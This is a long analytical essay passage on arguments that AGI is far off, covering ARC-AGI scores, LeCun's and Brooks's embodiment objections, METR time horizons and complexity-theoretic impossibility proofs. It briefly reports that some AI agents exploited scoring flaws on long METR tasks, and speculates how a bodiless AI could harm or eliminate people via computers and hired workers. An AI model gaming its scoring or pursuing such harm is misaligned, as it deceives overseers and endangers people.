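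Scores are also hard to compare because the cost per puzzle varies widely. In December 2025, the winning competition entry scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for 20 cents a puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent for $2.20, according to ARC Prize. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3 Pro reached 54 per cent for $30 a puzzle. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13 per cent of the public puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. A low score may therefore show only that some of the puzzles can be solved by inexpensive search.

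Astra's 99.9 per cent score cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 a session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got through about nine games a session, so each game cost at most about $21. Chollet's formula leaves out cost because it counts information, though he suggested in 2019 that others might want to add computing costs. Cost matters more for predictions about jobs, and it can fall quickly. On the standard setup, Astra's run at its highest reasoning level needed fewer actions than its run at a medium level, and so cost little more than half as much.

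### The goalposts

Scientific American describes a common complaint that sceptics raise the standard each time AI improves. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people do this to keep humanity special, dismissing a skill as merely mechanical once a machine has it.

Chollet answered an older version of this charge in 2019. He said that critics who were unimpressed by chess programs had a point, because the intelligence lay in the programmers who wrote them. He argued that no single skill proves a machine is intelligent, unless that skill is learning new tasks across a broad range. This is a good reason to discount Deep Blue, but it is harder to use against a system that passes a test of learning new tasks.

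The foundation replies that it only ever treated passing its tests as necessary for AGI, not sufficient. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, had already told Push to Talk in the spring of 2026 that beating ARC-AGI-3 would not mean AGI had arrived (*To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*). Models were still scoring under 1 per cent at the time. In September, ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but not AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said at Astra's launch that he personally believed his company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

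The reply works for ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't quite fit the original test. In 2019, Chollet suggested that a machine with human-level ability on ARC could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He called this claim "highly speculative" and warned that the test might have shortcuts, but he was still treating success as more than a necessary condition, which is a stronger claim than the foundation makes now.

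The foundation has defined AGI the same way at least since ARC-AGI-3 launched, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The tests change because they are meant to find whatever gap remains between AI and humans, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls "definitionally a moving target". That is a reasonable way to do research as long as each new test is easy for ordinary people, but the next ones may not be. The foundation is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, and most people have never improved an AI system or invented anything important. A machine that failed such a test could still match a typical human at learning.

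### How Chollet's view has changed

In 2024, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because the industry had become too focused on language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark this October, but it does not reliably reflect what he thinks now.

The paper on ARC-AGI-3, which lists Chollet as benchmark designer, says that reasoning models have some genuine ability to handle new problems. It predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. It also says that these models work well only where they already have plenty of knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly, which is close to Marcus's view of why AI advanced first in mathematics. According to the paper, efficient, paradigm-shifting innovation was still well out of reach in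 the spring of 2026.

Chollet underestimated how quickly models would master his own test, ARC-AGI-3. In the Hacker News discussion *GPT-6 Astra* (intenex and others), one user quotes him as saying in February that this would take "about one year", or less if the big companies trained for it. Astra did it a little over five months after the test's launch. Another statement in the discussion, apparently his, describes this progress as "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and predicts that the new models will challenge opinions people formed by using older ones. He was revising a forecast about a set of games, not about when AGI will arrive.

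## LeCun and Brooks on the physical world

The ARC-AGI-3 games take place on a small grid with fixed rules. Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks think the physical world is a harder problem, because objects slip and pedestrians step into the road. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. Brooks spent decades building robots at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. LeCun thinks language models learn from the wrong data in the wrong way. Brooks makes the narrower claim that the companies building humanoid robots are not collecting the data that would teach the robots to use their hands.

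### Why intelligence might need a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was attacking AI by the mid-1960s, when researchers were trying to write human knowledge down as rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that much of what people know is know-how that nobody has put into words. Most adults know how close to stand to a stranger in a queue, but a rule about distance would need further rules for crowded bars, hospitals and old friends. With his brother Stuart, he later described how people acquire skills. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver senses when to change. On their account, rules describe how beginners act, so a programmer who asks experts for their rules will not capture their expertise. Dreyfus thought know-how came from having a body and living among other people.

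This objection was strong against hand-written rules but is weaker against neural networks, which also learn skills from examples without anyone stating the rules.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what people now call Moravec's paradox. Programmers could fairly easily get a computer to play draughts or do well on an intelligence test, but they could not give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. He thought seeing feels easy to people because evolution has made them so good at it. LeCun still cites the paradox, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

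Early mobile robots built a detailed map of their surroundings and planned a route before moving. One that Moravec worked on in the 1970s stopped to compute for ten minutes or more after every metre. In the mid-1980s Brooks built robots without such a map. He layered simple behaviours, each linking sensors to motors. One kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third could take over and steer it to a particular place. He wrote in 1990 that the world "is its own best model". His group's six-legged robot Genghis scrambled over obstacles without planning where its feet should go. In *He’s the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, Fernholz quotes a 1997 film in which Brooks describes his research method as finding something that everyone in the field assumes "and negate that thing".

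In the 1990s Brooks's group built a humanoid called Cog, partly in the hope that a humanlike body would help a machine develop humanlike intelligence, but it never came close. Language models later became fluent without a body. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) admits that they did so without the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need, and that he was as astonished as most researchers. This is a large concession from someone who built his career on embodiment. The argument that intelligence requires a body remains strong for physical skills, but is now doubtful for other abilities.

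### LeCun's argument that errors compound

LeCun still defends a broader version. The first of his three main arguments, which he has presented in talks since 2023, is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of introducing an unrecoverable error. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which is about 0.004 per cent when *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

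The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot correct them. The table keeps the 1 per cent error rate but assumes the model can correct some of its errors.

| Steps | No repairs | 90% of errors repaired | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

Repairing errors greatly improves the chance of success, and current systems do a lot of it. Reasoning models recheck their work, and coding agents run a program, read the error message and try again. LeCun could fairly answer that the success rate in each column still falls towards zero as tasks get longer. To keep the same success rate on a task ten times as long, the share of errors left unrepaired has to be ten times smaller.

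METR's time horizons can test both assumptions. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long the tasks took people.

If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, an agent would succeed about half the time on tasks near its horizon. If it tried each task six times, all six attempts would turn out the same on fewer than one task in ten. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures therefore came from particular things it could not do, rather than from an accumulating risk of slips.

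The error rate has also been falling fast. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's latest estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows sevenfold in a year. Even if LeCun's formula were exactly right, this growth would mean that the error rate per minute of human work was falling to a seventh of its value each year.

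Even forecasters who expected fast progress have been too cautious. Cotra predicted in January that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

### How much the horizons show

The intervals are that wide because there are too few long tasks, and METR has warned since May that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16 per cent of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, because the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

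Statisticians have examined METR's time-horizon scale. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The rate of growth is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a doubling did not always represent the same amount of progress.

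A bigger concern is that the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, so they leave out work that doesn't fit that description. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own staff. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

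*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff did not think any of the evaluations that models designed for them were useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

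This is roughly where LeCun's formula should still apply. A coding agent can learn from a failed test that it has made a mistake, but it gets no such signal when a research plan is dull or an argument goes wrong on the second page, so the mistake stays in and later steps build on it. His first argument doesn't establish a general limit on language models, but it is a reason to expect slower progress where errors are hard to see.

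### The four-year-old and the chatbot

LeCun's second argument compares the data a child sees with the text used to train a model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, so at one byte per fibre per second, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes. The Qwen models in the experiments on impossible languages were trained on 18 trillion words and word fragments, which at four bytes each come to 72 trillion bytes, a similar amount.

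LeCun's estimates have varied with his assumptions. In early 2024 he used ten bytes per fibre and a smaller body of text, and said the child had seen 50 times as much data as the largest models. In later talks he used one byte per fibre and called the amounts about equal. He was still using the example of the four-year-old at a Paris conference in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports him as arguing that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Counting bytes can't establish this, because the claim is about what the data teaches.

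One objection to the byte count is that children who are blind from birth receive nothing through the optic nerve, yet learn to talk and reason much as other children do. Another is that most visual data is redundant, since one moment looks very similar to the next. LeCun replies to the second objection that a network that learns by prediction needs redundancy, because it can only discover structure where one part of the data helps to predict another.

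LeCun's comparison with driving is better evidence. He told an audience in Seoul in October that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site citing The Korea Herald. The few hours are misleading, because the teenager has also had some 16 years of watching things move, plus whatever evolution supplied. But LeCun would say that the machine lacks exactly those years of watching.

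### What text leaves out

The third argument is that people don't write down how the physical world behaves, because everybody already knows it. In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move.

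LeCun underestimated how much people reveal about the world when they write about other things. But answering a question about a table is easier than pushing one. A robot pushing a table with a full cup on it has to know how hard it can push before the cup tips over, and people rarely write down that kind of detail.

LeCun also argues that language models cannot truly reason or plan and, as Tech Times quotes him, "can't predict the consequences of their actions". This is now hard to defend in software, where an agent that finishes a day's programming has to anticipate what its changes will do, or at least notice quickly when it was wrong. In Seoul he acknowledged that the models excel at programming and mathematics, which he thinks involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. That is a big concession, because AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics.

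### JEPA and AMI Labs

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. A video model that predicts every pixel wastes computation on details that are unpredictable and don't matter, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter. A JEPA model predicts a summary of what comes next, without those details.

In outline, one network, the encoder, turns the current video clip *x* and the clip that follows, *y*, into lists of numbers, E(*x*) and E(*y*). A second network, the predictor, takes E(*x*), and sometimes an action *a* such as a movement of a robot's arm, and predicts E(*y*). Training reduces the distance between the prediction P(E(*x*), *a*) and the actual E(*y*). To plan, the system runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

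If the encoder turns every clip into the same list of numbers, the prediction is always perfect but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the technical work on JEPA aims to prevent it, for instance by penalising summaries that vary too little from clip to clip.

Meta released the best-known demonstration, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. The model was trained on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it in unfamiliar labs succeeded 65 to 80 per cent of the time at picking up new objects and putting them down. That is impressive for so little robot data, but these are among the simplest tasks a hand can do.

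LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, reportedly the largest seed round (a first major investment) in European history. Tech Times reported in June that the company had about a dozen staff and no product. The same article describes two preprints from LeCun's circle. One contains a formal proof about JEPA, but its guarantees depend heavily on how developers train the model. The other found that today's world models are brittle.

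By September, AMI Labs still had no product to describe. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) adds that even the partners and suppliers of such firms sometimes don't know what the firms are planning. The firms may be hiding good ideas from competitors, and it is reasonable for a company less than a year old to have no product. But LeCun has told the rest of the industry that its approach is wrong, and so far the evidence for his own approach is mostly theory and small demonstrations.

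LeCun also has rivals who share his interest in the physical world but reject his method. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released a model in September that generates up to a minute of video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model improves with more computing power and that the company expects this to continue. World Labs is therefore scaling a generative model, which LeCun considers the wrong way to learn about the world. Pascale Fung of AMI Labs claims in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁* that JEPA has an inherent structural advantage over such models. The test will be which kind of model makes robots work better, and that is not yet settled.

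### Brooks on robot hands

If LeCun is right that children learn mostly by watching, robots should be able to learn a great deal from video, and several companies are betting that they can. Figure, an American start-up, announced in September 2025 that it would teach its humanoids new skills from first-person videos of people at work. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up. Elon Musk, who heads Tesla, has said its Optimus robot could bring in $30 trillion in revenue.

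Brooks thinks this will fail because video doesn't record touch. He describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and muscles and tendons also sense force.

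Brooks also argues that learning from data worked elsewhere because engineers first put the data into a helpful form. He gives examples from speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which are usually said to have learned everything for themselves. Engineers split sound into frequency bands, which telephone engineers had worked out from human hearing. They designed image networks to recognise a cat in the same way wherever it appears, an idea from studies of the visual cortex. Language models learn from writing, which is itself a technology for capturing language. Nobody has invented an equivalent for touch, so we can't record it, send it to someone else or play it back.

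To train a robot today, operators typically steer it through a short task hundreds of times, and a network learns to imitate them. The operators get little or no sense of touch, and Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, guesses that the results are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is accurate enough for folding towels but not for buttoning a shirt, one of the tasks Holson has proposed for a humanoid Olympics.

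I find the point about missing data more convincing than the point about engineered inputs. Since 2020, researchers have shown that image networks can do without most of the built-in structure Brooks describes if they have enough training data. Careful engineering may be a substitute for data, so it still matters in robotics, where data is scarce. The match experiment is also less decisive than it looks, because the woman did eventually light the match. This suggests that some clumsy but useful work may be possible with very little touch. It doesn't show that a robot could manage without touch from the start, because she had a lifetime of touch to draw on and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

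If touch data is the obstacle, engineers can try to collect it. Brooks describes an MIT project in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached, so that the robot's touch sensors record what happens as the person works. He calls this a step forward but still a long way from human touch. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why he isn't building humanoids, so he has a commercial reason to want the fashion for them to end.

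### Brooks's record as a forecaster

Brooks's predictions are unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of them, with dates, and he has promised to review them every January until 2050. In July 2026 he tidied up the list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and judged several of them early. The table gives a selection.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position in July 2026 |
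|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo, the leader, is aiming for ten this year |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot that carries parcels from a van into a house | Demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
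| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration not before 2026 | None yet |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | Brooks expects to have been too optimistic |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts language models |

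In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks judges that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. This is a fair assessment of his predictions about robots and cars. Many people thought he was a pessimist in 2018, but he turned out to be closer to the truth than they were.

Brooks scores his predictions generously in places, though. Most of them are that something will not happen before a certain year, so he is also right if it never happens. He counts language models as what comes after deep learning, although they are a form of deep learning. He also predicted that no US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up points before 2032. Waymo appears to offer exactly that, but Brooks puts it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" and claims accuracy because people still help the cars remotely.

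Brooks's record is a better reason to trust his predictions about robots than those about language models. He admits that in 2018 he had no idea language models would be the next big thing. One of his new predictions for the decade to 2036 is that robot hands will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and he has earned some trust on that subject.

### Robots and driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driverless taxis in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. Brooks expected it to succeed. Its nearest rival, Amazon's Zoox, served small areas of two cities. Brooks said Tesla's taxis still had a human driver on board or following close behind. But in May Waymo stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars helped jam the north side of San Francisco for hours.

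The system's limits were clearest on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood still and blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

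Brooks treats this human help as evidence that the cars don't really drive themselves, which seems too strict. A service that needs an occasional instruction is very different from one that needs a driver in every car, and Brooks himself says the rate of human intervention will determine whether the business makes money. But during the power cut, a fleet of cars met an unusual situation all at once, which is the kind of failure Gary Marcus warned about in 2016.

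Robots that handle objects are further behind. The standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, much as in the 1960s, and one German firm sells over 1,000 varieties of it. Robots do much of the remaining handling with suction cups. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. The robots that have succeeded in homes do a single job, cleaning floors, and iRobot has sold 55 million of them.

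Investors are nevertheless moving money into what they call "physical AI". AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who, in his eighth year of studying language models, began to feel he was reaching a dead end. More money and talent could speed up progress, but they have not yet produced a general-purpose robot.

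### Does AGI need a body?

Alan Turing considered this question in a 1948 report that Brooks quotes. He wrote that the sure way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result roam the countryside, where "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". He judged this too slow and impractical, and suggested starting with a brain that had no body. He listed five things it might do: games such as chess, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He worried that learning languages depended too much on senses and movement, but machines without bodies now do all five.

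Whether that adds up to AGI depends on the definition. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria even if robots stayed as clumsy as they are today. By the standard in OpenAI's charter, AGI could arrive a decade or more later if Brooks is right. Many office jobs also involve some physical work, but a company could reorganise them to leave that work to people, as Waymo does when it pays someone to shut a car door.

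A dangerous AI would not need a body either. It could do damage through computers, including those that run banks and hospitals, or by persuading and paying people to act for it. Waymo's use of gig workers shows how cheaply people can be hired to do physical tasks for software. LeCun does not believe that AI threatens human extinction, but his and Brooks's arguments about the physical world would not rule it out.

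Clumsy robots offer some protection, because power stations and chip factories depend on human workers. An AI that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity and its supply of chips. If Brooks is right about robot hands, this will remain true well into the 2030s. But this dependence would not stop an AI from causing a smaller catastrophe, and it would not stop an AI that failed to plan that far ahead from getting rid of people.

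The protection would also end sooner if AI sped up robotics research. Brooks's dates assume that people do the research at the usual pace. Automated researchers could design better sensors and test control programs in simulation far faster than people can. They would still need data on how real objects feel, which a robot hand can collect only one grasp at a time. Companies could collect it faster by running thousands of hands at once, but would first have to build them.

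## Attempts to prove that human-level AI is out of reach

LeCun and Brooks describe obstacles that a better design or better sensors might remove. A few critics claim to have found a mathematical one that no engineer can remove. A valid proof of this kind would be stronger than any forecast. Forecasters have to revise their dates when a surprising model comes out, but a theorem about every possible learning method would also cover methods that nobody has invented yet, including LeCun's.

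The most ambitious recent attempt is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). It grants that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that thinks like a person could exist, but it claims to prove that finding one by machine learning is intractable.

### What "intractable" means

Suppose a courier has 100 parcels and two vans, and wants both vans to carry exactly the same weight. There are about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide the parcels. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 20,000 years. With 50 parcels it would finish in under a millisecond, because each extra parcel doubles the number of divisions. Faster methods exist, but if the weights can be numbers of any length, the worst-case time for every known method still grows exponentially.

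Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The parcel problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If any NP-hard problem were tractable, all of those problems would be too. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues also depends on that assumption.

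### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of how a person acted in a given situation. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves roughly as people do.

"Roughly" is a very low standard here. Let *B* be the set of possible behaviours and *B_s* the ones a person might show in situation *s*. A program *A* succeeds if

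Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. If people might do any of 2 things out of 1,000, chance is 0.2 per cent. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², Dr. Ingenia's program has to be right 0.21 per cent of the time. Her method doesn't even have to find such a program every time, only with a probability that isn't negligible.

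### The proof

The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that pair a string of *n* binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. Telling the two cases apart can be hard because a short program can produce output that looks random, as a good cipher does to anyone without the key. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues rely on that proof for the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance.

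Their own argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has an efficient method that always meets her standard.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call each string a "situation" and each single digit a "behaviour", and give the examples to her method.
3. Test the program that it produces on new examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If the method works only 1 per cent of the time, 500 runs will still produce a success with a probability above 99 per cent.
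5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since that is impossible (on the usual assumption), Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations. They make the same claim about single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because an efficient way to make and assemble the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole.

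They also argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable procedure that provably finds it. That is fair if "inevitable" means certain. But most companies and forecasters are making predictions, and engineers often succeed with methods that aren't guaranteed to work.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second step of the proof. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, whereas Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on the artificial examples, and there would be no contradiction. The paper he criticises uses the same letter, *D*, for both kinds of data, and its appendix assumes that the method works "regardless of the distribution". The proof shows only that no efficient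 method can learn every efficiently computable pattern, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

The courier's problem is NP-hard in general but easy with ordinary parcels. Suppose every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms, up to 30. The courier can then add parcels one at a time and list every total that one van could carry. With parcels of 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 kg, each van must carry 5 kg. After the first parcel the possible totals are 0 and 3. After the second they are 0, 1, 3 and 4, and after the third they are 0 to 5, so the first three parcels can go in one van and the rest in the other. For 100 parcels the list never has more than 3,001 entries, and the job takes about 300,000 additions at most. The problem becomes hard when the weights run to about thirty digits each, far more than any real parcel's weight has.

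*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* points out that predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in general, but natural proteins belong to a few thousand families of shapes. AlphaFold learned to exploit that structure.

Human behaviour has structure too. A record of human chess moves follows the rules of chess, and human sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy adds that replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for photographs" would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that computers cannot learn to classify ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, which they learned to do in 2012. It would also imply that they cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

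He does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible. Human behaviour might be hard to learn, but the proof doesn't show that it is. I think this objection is decisive if the theorem is taken as a result about people.

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer, although Guerzhoy's reply has since come out in the journal that published their paper. Guerzhoy does address one defence, which he attributes to the paper and to van Rooij herself, that the proof allows only data that an efficient process could generate. He answers that this excludes too little. An efficient process can generate gibberish that no person would write. It can also generate the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly reverse it, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that.

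### What a valid proof would need

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of a property that makes it hard to learn. It would also have to show that even learning methods suited to the task would fail. Every learning method favours some patterns over others, and the networks that succeeded with photographs did so partly because their design favoured the patterns found in photographs. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that cognitive scientists are far from a theory of human abilities, so by their own account nobody has the description the proof needs.

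One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results no learner could predict. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do so in their heads, because working memory is small. With pen and paper they can do more, but then they write down the intermediate steps, which makes the algorithm easier to learn.

A proof would also have to apply to situations of the size people face. Intractability describes how the required computation grows as the input size, *n*, increases without limit. A method that takes 2^(*n*/1,000) steps is exponential, yet it needs only about 1,000 steps when *n* is 10,000. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that the required computation becomes astronomical at human levels of complexity, but NP-hardness alone doesn't establish at what size that happens.

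This is a real difficulty because van Rooij and colleagues set a low standard. They write that existing systems fail to meet it, but any modern chatbot meets it in conversation. Almost every random string of letters is gibberish, so a program that gives a plausible human reply even one time in a hundred does far better than chance. They could say that systems fail only as situations become more complex, but they would then need to explain why that should happen before machines can do most human work.

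Even a valid proof might not rule out AGI as companies define it. Dr. Ingenia's system has to imitate people, while OpenAI's charter requires only that a system outperform them at work. Developers also give their models information that she lacks, such as whether a program ran or a proof checker accepted a proof.

AI's recent results in mathematics bear on this only indirectly. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-hard in general, yet Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. So even when a type of problem is hard in general, the particular problems people care about may be solvable. But success at proving theorems does not show that a machine can learn all of human behaviour, much of which nobody can check as precisely as a proof.

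Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, adds an argument from our own existence. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could do this tractably, either the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reason to doubt that every way of making minds is intractable. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues' narrower claim about learning from samples of human behaviour, because evolution did not use such samples and took billions of years.

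### Lucas and Penrose

An older argument denies that human thought is computation of the ordinary kind. It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence about numbers, *G*, that in effect states that the axioms do not prove *G*. If the axioms did prove *G*, they would lead to a contradiction. So if they are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, they do not prove *G*, and *G* is true.

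The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a computer doing mathematics is equivalent to such a set of axioms. The computer can never prove its own *G*, but a human mathematician can see that *G* is true. He concluded that no computer can match the human mind, since this holds for every computer. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument from 1989 and proposed that the brain uses physics that no ordinary computer can reproduce.

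The standard objection is that the mathematician has only seen that *G* is true *if* the axioms are consistent, and the computer can prove that as well. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician would have to know that the axioms are consistent. It may be impossible for anyone to know this about a program complicated enough to match a human mind. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms from which Gottlob Frege was deriving arithmetic.

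*Paradigms for computation* says it is too early to call Lucas and Penrose empirically wrong, but that computers' growing skill at mathematics suggests that they are. Strictly, no AI proof could refute them, because a proof that a checker accepts stays within one set of axioms. But nearly all human mathematics stays within standard axioms too, so even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine could do almost everything that mathematicians are paid to do.

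### Landgrebe and Smith

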